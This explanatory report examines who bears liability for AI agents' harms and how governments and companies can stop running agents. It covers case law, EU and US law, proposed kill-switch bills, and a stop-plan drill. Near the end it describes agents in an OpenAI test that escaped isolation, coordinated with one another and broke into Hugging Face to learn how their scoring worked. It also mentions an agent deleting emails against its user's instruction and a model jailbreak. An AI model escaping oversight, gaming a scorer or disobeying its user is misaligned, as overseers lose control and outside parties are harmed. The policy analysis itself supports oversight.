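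In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, over inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

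The decision is often cited, but it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information rather than an agent that took an action. It rested on negligence, so it doesn't make deployers liable for every error. The tribunal also didn't have to decide whether the airline could recover its loss from the chatbot's supplier, which made no difference to the customer.

California has since barred this defence. Under AB 316, a state law in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The wording covers everyone from the company that trained the model to the person who gave the agent its task.

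AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. According to Humanoid Liability, an unsigned website on robot law, a defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, that the claimant was partly at fault, or that the defendant took ordinary care. A developer can therefore still blame the deployer's careless settings, and the deployer can blame the developer's poor testing.

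Srinivasan (2026) criticises AB 316 and the EU AI Act for assuming a simple line from developer to deployer to user. He wants policymakers to require systems that make agents' actions traceable. Without a way to trace those actions, a claimant may know that one of five companies was careless but be unable to prove which.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985.

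The new Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, notes that the Directive counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and this could include the developer of a model that caused the fault in an agent. If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the whole sum from either, and the companies then settle their shares between themselves.

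Claimants also get help with proof. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A breach of mandatory safety rules can create the same presumption if the rules are meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

The Directive covers only some kinds of harm, and only harm to people, not companies. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. They can't claim for a purely financial loss or discrimination alone. The Directive would therefore not cover many of the agent accidents and examples described so far. PocketOS lost business data, E lost money on tickets, and the recruitment agent treated applicants unfairly. Those affected in such cases have to rely on contracts, negligence or other laws. The European Commission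 withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based AI liability in 2025, so each country's law still governs negligence.

Distributors and platforms can usually be held liable only if the injured person can't find a responsible company in the EU. The person can then ask the distributor to name one, and a distributor that fails to do so within a month can itself be liable. The same rule covers an online marketplace where consumers buy from traders, but only if the marketplace presents the product in a way that makes an average consumer think it comes from the marketplace itself or a trader under its control. A registry of free skills, such as ClawHub, might fall outside this rule because its users may not be buying anything from a trader.

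The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a calendar connector is exempt, but a company that builds the connector into a paid agent is liable for the whole agent, including the connector. The exemption is less certain for a company that gives away a model's weights and earns money by hosting it. A court would have to decide whether the free release was part of the company's business.

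### Keeping control can keep liability

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that a defect had probably not existed when it first sold the product. The revised Directive removes much of this defence while the product is within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control while it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. It also controls changes and components that it makes, authorises or consents to.

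Suppose a vendor sells an agent in 2027. What the vendor keeps after the handoff determines which later defects it may have to answer for:

| What happens after the sale | Who may answer for the resulting defect |
|---|---|
| The vendor sends a faulty update | Vendor |
| The vendor could send a safety update but doesn't | Vendor |
| An online service that the agent needs goes wrong, and the vendor supplied it or agreed to its connection | Vendor, and possibly the company that runs the service |
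| The customer installs an add-on that the vendor approved | Vendor, and possibly the add-on's maker |
| The customer substantially modifies the agent without the vendor's consent, then puts it into service or sells it | Customer, as the new manufacturer |

The customer in the last row can avoid liability by showing that the modification didn't affect the defective part of the agent. The vendor still answers for defects that existed when it sold the agent. For example, a firm that retrains an agent's ranking model doesn't become liable for a fault in the vendor's original login system.

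A vendor that wants to limit its liability therefore has some reason to hand over everything and end its involvement. Customers should be wary of such an offer, because they would lose the party best able to repair the agent, which might also have had to pay for later defects. A vendor that hosts the agent can hardly end its involvement, since it has to keep running and changing the software.

Control in the Directive's sense depends mainly on updates and changes, not on the power to switch an agent off, so a cloud company doesn't become the agent's manufacturer just because it can shut down a server. But if the company learns that the agent is injuring people and does nothing, a claimant in some countries could argue that the company was negligent.

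### What contracts can and can't shift

Contracts between companies in the chain commonly use three kinds of clause to shift losses:

- A cap limits what one company can owe the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year.
- A disclaimer excludes certain promises, for instance that the agent will work without errors.
- An indemnity obliges one company to cover the other's losses, such as the cost of an outsider's lawsuit.

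The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, says that developers routinely use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. This is plausible because smaller companies have little bargaining power against a large developer, but the institute's summary gives no figures on how common these terms are.

These clauses do not bind people who never agreed to them. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot can claim in full from its manufacturer, regardless of the manufacturer's contract with the restaurant. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability even to an injured customer who signed it. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

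### A worked example

A property management firm in the EU uses an agent that opens and closes water valves in its buildings. The vendor that built the agent also updates it. In 2028, after a faulty update, the agent reopens the valve on a pipe that a plumber has disconnected. The water destroys €100,000 worth of belongings in the flat of a neighbour who has no contract with either company. The agent had sent a leak warning an hour earlier, but the firm had switched off night-time alerts.

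The vendor is liable for a defective product because it controlled the update. The firm is liable for carelessness. Suppose national law lets the neighbour collect the full €100,000 from either company, and a court sets the vendor's share at 60% and the firm's at 40%. The neighbour gets €100,000 in every case below, but the contract changes who bears the loss in the end.

| Contract between vendor and firm | If the neighbour first claims from the firm | If the neighbour first claims from the vendor |
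|---|---|---|
| No relevant clause | Firm €40,000, vendor €60,000 | Firm €40,000, vendor €60,000 |
| The vendor owes the firm at most €12,000, one year's fees | Firm €88,000, vendor €12,000 | Firm €40,000, vendor €60,000 |
| The firm indemnifies the vendor in full | Firm €100,000, vendor nothing | Firm €100,000, vendor nothing |
| The same indemnity, but the firm can pay only €30,000 | Firm €30,000, vendor €70,000 | Firm €30,000, vendor €70,000 |

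In the second row, the firm pays the neighbour €100,000 and asks the vendor for its €60,000 share, but gets only €12,000 because of the cap on what the vendor owes the firm. The cap makes no difference if the neighbour claims from the vendor instead, so the firm could end up paying €48,000 more because the neighbour claimed from it first.

As the last row shows, an indemnity is worth only what the company behind it can pay. A vendor that relies on indemnities from small customers should ask about their insurance. A customer can ask that the cap not apply to outsiders' injuries and property damage, and check that its own insurance covers what the agent does.

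### Competing views of who should pay

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), spoke about agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. According to Hennis, he sees agents as tools and resisted the idea that they "break loose" with wills of their own. He said nobody asks what to do about a tool that has done what someone told it to. He added that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the audit trails showed the systems carrying out instructions.

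He made these remarks at a conference and they are not a rule, but his agency can act on them. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, over incidents in which agents left their test environments. He expects companies to need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied.

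Ferguson's principle leaves little room to blame the machine, but it is harder to apply after a handoff, because the developer, the deployer and the user each direct part of what the agent does. Hennis notes that Reuters read Ferguson's remarks as being about developers, but argues that the person who gives the instruction often works for the deployer. It is also unclear how the principle applies when an agent disobeys. For example, Summer Yue told OpenClaw not to act without her approval, and it deleted her emails anyway.

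Others want developers to bear more of the responsibility. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on 2 December in the online law and policy journal Just Security, Rossini (2026) argued that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a model bill for US states that would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where someone else has substantially altered the model. The bill would also allow joint liability along the chain. The institute argues that developers are best placed to prevent harm because they choose the training data, tests and safeguards.

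That argument is strong when the fault is in the model, where a deployer could not see or fix it. It is much weaker when a deployer gives a sound model far too much access. The PocketOS deletion had causes on both sides, because the agent misread its task and the token's permissions were too broad.

A third approach divides liability according to what each party could have prevented. The position paper *AI Agents & Liability* starts from the question of who is best able to prevent harm. An article in Lawfare argues that users should answer for more as they become better able to make informed decisions about an agent. If developers had to pay for every misuse, they might hold back imperfect but useful tools. Users would in turn need developers to tell them about a system's limitations.

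This approach best matches how control is divided after a handoff, but it makes lawsuits slow and expensive because a court has to find out what each party knew and could do. Joint liability spares the victim much of that burden, since the victim can collect from one company and leave the companies to argue over their shares. However, a company with a small share may have to pay a bankrupt partner's share as well.

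The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a simpler rule that whoever runs the model is responsible for everything it does. If Google ran Moonshot's Kimi on its own hardware, Google would answer for it. The rule would leave someone to hold responsible when an open-weight model's developer is out of reach. But it would also make a cloud company liable for harm caused by a customer's instructions, which the company may have no right to read.

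### The US debate over lawsuits and rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Ferguson also thinks it is too early for new laws and wants to see first whether product liability and consumer protection are enough.

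Liability can adapt to new products faster than detailed rules, and it gives companies a financial reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. But it works only if existing law makes someone liable. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute that Amazon invoked against Perplexity, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that this intent requirement fits badly when an agent breaks in without anyone meaning it to. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

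The AI Agent Accountability Act, one of several proposals from members of Congress, would amend the hacking statute. The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, is described in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). It would make an operator criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Under such a test, Moonshot's removal of security material from K3.1 Pro's training could count in the company's favour, but the model's hacking score remained high, which could count against the company.

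Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, covers AI products generally. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that it would let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises, in some cases without proving fault. Deployers would be liable if they modified or misused a system. They could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and able to pay. This would protect a small business that used an agent as its maker intended, unless the victim had nobody else to collect from.

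The politics don't follow party lines. Hawley is a Republican, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with the White House and much of his party. His bill and the administration's policy both rely on liability, but they differ on whether current law is enough. The hacking statute requires intent, which is good evidence that current law isn't enough, at least for break-ins that nobody intended.

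### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

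One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation, and much of the early blame fell on them. Elish argues that the design of the system made such mistakes likely, while attention went to the people who made them.

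The death of a pedestrian during Uber's self-driving tests in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had given her a monotonous task that people are known to do badly.

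An office worker who approves an agent's actions can end up in a similar position. If she has to decide on 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each, even if she takes no breaks. She may see a one-line summary such as "update supplier details" but not the email that led the agent to request a change to a bank account number. When the money goes to a thief, the audit trail shows that she approved the change. Under a rule that makes whoever gave the instruction liable, she or her employer looks responsible, although the vendor designed the screen and the employer set the pace.

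The employer would usually pay the compensation, but the employee who reviews the agent's requests could still lose her job or her reputation. A fair inquiry would ask whether she could see the relevant facts, understand them in the time available, and refuse a request without being penalised for slowing the work. Logs can help establish this if they record what the screen showed her, how long she had, and what she clicked. Before accepting the role, she can ask for the power to pause the agent and a written limit on how many requests she must review per hour.

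## When a government can order an agent stopped

Compensation comes only after the harm. If an agent is still causing damage and the companies that could stop it won't, a public body may be able to order one of them to stop it. That depends on whom the body can order, what the order can cover, and what must happen before it can issue the order.

Besides AI laws, regulators often use older laws about a particular activity to halt AI systems. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023. In Perez's study of past incidents, agencies and other executive bodies accounted for 58 of the 241 stops, and courts for another 41. So an agent that drives a car probably has a regulator that can halt it, even in a country with no AI law, while one that books flights or edits code probably doesn't.

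### What AI laws allow

Perez's survey covers forty instruments, including national laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, which lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires companies to build in a way to halt a system. These are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

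The choice of instruments makes stop requirements look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or company commitments, most of which are not binding. Of the remaining eighteen, seven have a stop requirement.

Of the seven instruments, only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The EU act leaves this to the company using the system and its staff, so only Korea and Vietnam expressly let a public authority order a running system to be stopped. The other four instruments restrict a service or someone's use of a system. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone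 else.

| Law | Who can give the order | What it reaches | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The responsible state agency | A running system | A serious incident |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | A running system | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | A company's provision of a system | An investigation that finds a breach of the act |
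| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | A national market surveillance authority | A system's availability on the market | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | A general-purpose model's availability on the market | The Commission's own decision that a measure is necessary |
| China, measures of 2023 and 2026 | The relevant regulators | A service | A serious violation, or one the provider refuses to correct |

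Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the work between companies and the state most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system. The state agency can also require a suspension or recall "when necessary", without first showing that the company failed to act. It can issue such an order for a new system only after an incident. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, a risk of serious harm is enough during a transition period of twelve or eighteen months, even if no incident has occurred.

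Since 2020, the head of a Korean government agency has been able to "request" an emergency shutdown from anyone who develops, uses or provides the technology, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an agency might request the shutdown of a system that lacks one. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and has no dedicated body to support it. Korea's newer AI act funds research into how to carry out such a shutdown, which suggests the method is still unsettled.

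The EU's AI Act gives national authorities powers over agents on the market. If an authority finds that an agent breaks the Act and presents a risk, it can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the agent within 15 working days at most. It can also demand action on a high-risk agent that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The powers can cover agents already in use, because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already have. Their main weakness is speed, since a deadline of up to three weeks is little help against an agent that buys another plane ticket every four minutes. The high-risk duties also don't start until December 2027, so authorities have few breaches to act on before then.

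Article 93(1)(c) is the only binding provision in the survey that targets the general-purpose model an agent is built on. It lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A provider that refuses can be fined on the same scale as a company that breaks the high-risk rules. The power is strong but imprecise, because withdrawing a model affects every agent built on it, including the harmless ones.

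### The June 2026 directive

The United States has no AI law that lets an authority halt a running system, but in June 2026 it stopped two models using export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Perez, the company had ninety minutes to comply.

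Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government issued the order because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government never published the directive or disclosed a specific national security finding, so outsiders can't judge whether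 the danger justified the order.

Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a limited group of American organisations.
- On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X.
- On 1 July, nineteen days after the order, Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own platforms.

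The cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to restore access to the model later, but no date was confirmed, according to American Companies, a business news site. Customers who had bought access through them therefore could not count on getting the model back on 1 July. The same site reports that Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of tested attempts.

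The order named only foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too. A government can stop a service for one group of users without affecting others only if the company can separate them. A firm that builds on someone else's model can ask the vendor which customers it can cut off separately and how the vendor would warn the rest.

The order also cut off the models without shutting down the agents built on them. Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reported that requests to Fable 5 began returning "not found" errors. The programs that sent those requests still had their credentials and unfinished tasks, though. An agent that had booked a flight but not yet a hotel could not have continued unless its deployer had prepared another model. The site advised readers to switch to one of Anthropic's older models and to keep a second vendor's model tested and ready.

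That advice is sound for a business, but it makes it harder for a government to stop an agent. If the agent itself is dangerous, withdrawing its model achieves little when the program automatically switches to another. A deployer can solve this by letting the program switch models after an ordinary failure but not after an order to stop the agent.

Sometimes a government can get a company to act without issuing an order. Later in June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6, under protest, because the government asked it to.

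### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9917, would let the government order an AI agent stopped, a power that American AI law lacks. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test. The House referred the bill to its subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and it has not become law.

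U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company only if all of these are true:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, or a product that contains one.
- It offers that technology to others, for example through an API or a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

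In the travel-booking example, the bill would probably cover developer A if A is one of the largest AI companies. Deployer B, which wrote the agent's program, would be far too small to be covered. The bill would not cover cloud company C just for renting B a server, although it might cover a cloud company that sells access to such a model. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

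Each covered company would have to be able to take four measures:

1. Stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output.
2. End users' access to the technology.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use.
4. Shut the technology down.

The third measure is the most useful against a single agent, because it could stop B's booking agent without affecting A's other customers. But none of the four measures ends B's program or cancels its credentials.

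The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and loss of control. The response would have to be proportionate.

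*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is broader than that in one way, but narrower in another because an incident must already have happened. A newly discovered jailbreak would not count, so the bill would not have authorised the June directive. The bill also would not repeal export controls, so the Commerce Department could issue another directive.

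It is broader because loss of control includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that definition could cover the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, an accident that was not catastrophic. Preventing excessive orders would then depend mostly on the requirement that the response be proportionate.

The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applied when its agents attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking part in a test. The government could reply that an attack on an outside company's systems is no longer part of a test, and the bill doesn't settle which reading is right.

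After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the data a system records about its own operation). This would let investigators examine the version that caused the harm, even if the company later replaced it. The company would also have to notify operators and users where feasible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check that it had, for instance by inspecting the site. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

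A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the system. A company could fix the fault and still not know what it had to prove, or to whom, before restarting.

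TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses could lose a model they depend on. The bill would partly address this by requiring the department, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version.

### S.B. 1047 and copies outside the developer's control

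California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement two years earlier, in S.B. 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every derivative "controlled by the developer".

Those last words address the fear that the bill would have required developers to recall every copy of an open-weight model. If it had applied to Moonshot's Kimi K3, Moonshot would have had to be able to shut down the K3 it hosted and any versions it ran, but not copies on other people's servers. Developers could therefore still have released open-weight models under the bill, but a full shutdown would have left the downloaded copies running.

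S.B. 1047 partly covered that gap by extending the shutdown duty, in certain circumstances, to operators of large computing clusters. A cluster operator can stop a copy on its own machines regardless of who trained the model. This duty would not help with a smaller model on someone's own computer, where only the person running it can comply with an order.

The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't limit its duties to copies the company controls. It only directs the department to consider, when updating the definitions, how developers make weights available. If Congress takes up the bill, it could adopt S.B. 1047's wording to remove doubt about whether the duties extend to copies outside the company's control.

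### An emergency power over hosting companies

No law in Perez's survey covers the servers an agent runs on, their processors or their power supply. Perez proposes emergency legislation to fill part of this gap. It would let the agency that oversees an AI system order companies to interrupt specified activity by agents when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. The order could go to companies that rent out computing power, host models or run the gateways that carry agents' requests to their tools.

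Such a power would apply to an open-weight model on a rented server, even if its developer was abroad or unknown. It would also solve a problem for cloud company C, which has the technical means to shut down the booking agent's server but may do so only on grounds set out in its contract with B.

The agency would still have to know whom to order. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it took four days to trace the attack to OpenAI. During that time, an agency would not have known which company's servers to stop.

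A bigger danger is that the agency stops the wrong thing, or far too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced it with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

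Perez would therefore require each order to identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons and limit disruption to other users. Each order would also state the conditions for restarting and who could certify that the company had met them. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could get a prompt review. Companies would have to verify that an order was genuine, because an impostor could otherwise use the emergency procedure to shut down a competitor.

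Even a justified stop can harm people who depend on the service, such as patients at a hospital that uses an agent to sort them by urgency. Perez would oblige hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without the AI system, such as sorting patients, authorising payments or supplying water. This would mean paying for staff and equipment that are rarely needed, but these would also help during an ordinary outage. Perez also wants the companies involved to agree, before they deploy the agent, on a plan for interrupting it.

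When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air finish their flights, and allowed the planes to return to service only after required repairs. An order to stop an agent could similarly let it finish a step that would be dangerous to abandon, then specify what must change before it restarts.

A government could also abuse the power, for instance by halting an agent shortly before an election because journalists or a rival party relied on it. The secrecy of the June directive shows how little a government may disclose about its reasons. Courts have disagreed on whether the government retaliated against Anthropic in the company's dispute with the Department of War.

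The safeguards against mistaken orders would help here too. A court can test the government's written reasons, and the government must justify the order again to extend it past its expiry date. But a review after the halt is a poor remedy if the election is already over.

Two American laws divide this decision between an agency and a court in different ways. Under workplace safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close a plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order for up to sixty days if going to court first isn't feasible. Requiring a court order first protects better against abuse but takes longer. A law on AI agents could combine the two approaches by letting an agency order an immediate halt that ends after two days unless a judge extends it.

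## Stopping an agent that runs across several organisations

A government order to stop an agent goes to one company, which may control only part of the agent. The other companies have to halt their parts too, in a sequence that doesn't make things worse. They can do this much faster if they agree on who does what before the agent starts work.

### A stop plan, step by step

The same steps apply whether the first warning comes from a customer, an engineer or an official. In an emergency, different people can carry out different steps at the same time.

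1. Agree on a plan before deployment. For each organisation, the plan names someone on duty who may halt its part without asking anyone else, and a way to reach that person that doesn't depend on the agent. Plans go out of date when a company changes its host or adds a connector, so whoever makes the change should update the plan first.
2. Identify the agent and its operator. A deployer may run thousands of copies under one name, and someone in a hurry may stop the wrong one. An outsider who can't tell whose agent it is should block it in their own systems first and look for the operator afterwards.
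3. Choose where to halt first. The best place is usually wherever someone can stop the worst harm soonest, even if the program keeps running for a while. A program that loses one tool may find another, so people should prepare the second halt while they carry out the first.
4. Revoke credentials, including any that the agent found, created or passed to other agents. Some tokens will keep working until they expire, and a shared key may also support programs that have to keep running.
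5. Keep the logs. Each company should turn off automatic deletion and copy its records before it rebuilds or restarts anything. Logs often contain other customers' data, so the companies need to agree in advance what they may share.
6. Cancel pending actions, such as scheduled emails, queued orders and tasks that the agent gave to other agents. The only list of them may be in the memory of a program that somebody has just shut down.
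7. Confirm the halt with every party. Each company checks its own records and reports the time of the last action it can see. "We've turned it off" isn't enough, because another copy may be running elsewhere.
8. Repair the effects. One company should coordinate refunds, corrections and warnings, or outsiders may get contradictory messages or none. If staff leave a repair to another agent, they should check its work, because it may have the same fault.
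9. Decide who may restart the agent. A company that finds nothing wrong with its own part may switch it back on while the cause is still present elsewhere. The plan should name the people who must agree and what they have to see first.

Laws give little help with the last step, as Perez's survey showed, so the companies have to settle it themselves.

### A timed drill

Deployer B, which made the travel agent that kept buying tickets to Lisbon, has since added a weekend telephone number. B and user E decide to rehearse stopping the agent on a Saturday night. B connects a copy of the agent to an imitation airline site, a test card and a test mailbox, then recreates the fault. At 22:00 the agent buys the ticket it was asked for, and it then tries to buy another every four minutes. The times are invented.

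| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 22:04 | The agent buys a second ticket |
| 22:05 | E sees the payment alert |
| 22:07 | E blocks the card |
| 22:08 | The agent's next purchase fails, and E calls B |
| 22:10 | B's engineer answers, but E doesn't know which of B's running copies is the faulty one |
| 22:12 | The agent buys a ticket with a travel voucher it found in the mailbox |
| 22:14 | The engineer finds the right copy from a booking reference |
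| 22:15 | The engineer freezes the program, then copies its logs and memory |
| 22:20 | The engineer ends the program and turns off automatic restart |
| 22:25 | E finishes cancelling the agent's access to the mailbox |
| 22:27 | B finds and cancels an email to E's hosts, scheduled for Sunday at 08:00 |
| 22:35 | Cloud company C confirms that no other copy is running, but developer A can't confirm that requests to its model have stopped |

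The agent bought two unwanted tickets in the 11 minutes before B froze it. Blocking the card was the right first move, but neither E nor B had listed the voucher as something the agent could spend. Finding the right copy also took four minutes. If E had been able to read out a run number, the engineer could have frozen the agent at 22:11, before the voucher purchase.

Developer A sees thousands of requests but can't tell which came from E's agent, because B uses one key for all its customers. B can fix this by attaching the run number to every request. Someone also has to check the schedule, because watching for further purchases would not have revealed the Sunday email.

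The rehearsal continues after the halt. The mock airline refunds the card payment at once but wants a written request before it restores the voucher. B's engineer has already corrected the search of the spam folder and wants to restart. The plan requires E to agree too, and E waits to do so until the hosts have the right arrival time. B and E then make the changes and repeat the drill, this time to try to freeze the agent before it buys more than one extra ticket.

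### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI hadn't handed the agents to anyone, and the two companies had no agreement about them, but the incident shows in detail what happens when several organisations have to stop the same agents without a plan.

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards turned off, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

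The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of it comes mostly from the company's own technical report, which OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. OpenAI's staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that they don't need to stop the test. |
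| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the software store that the agents had misused offline and revokes their credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
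| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |

Hugging Face could halt the attack without knowing its source because it controlled the systems under attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but still didn't know which model the attackers were using. METR's analysis of the agents' records supports the date they lost access. But many of the agents, including all the central coordinators METR identified, had already stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face's defences therefore don't explain the whole drop in activity.

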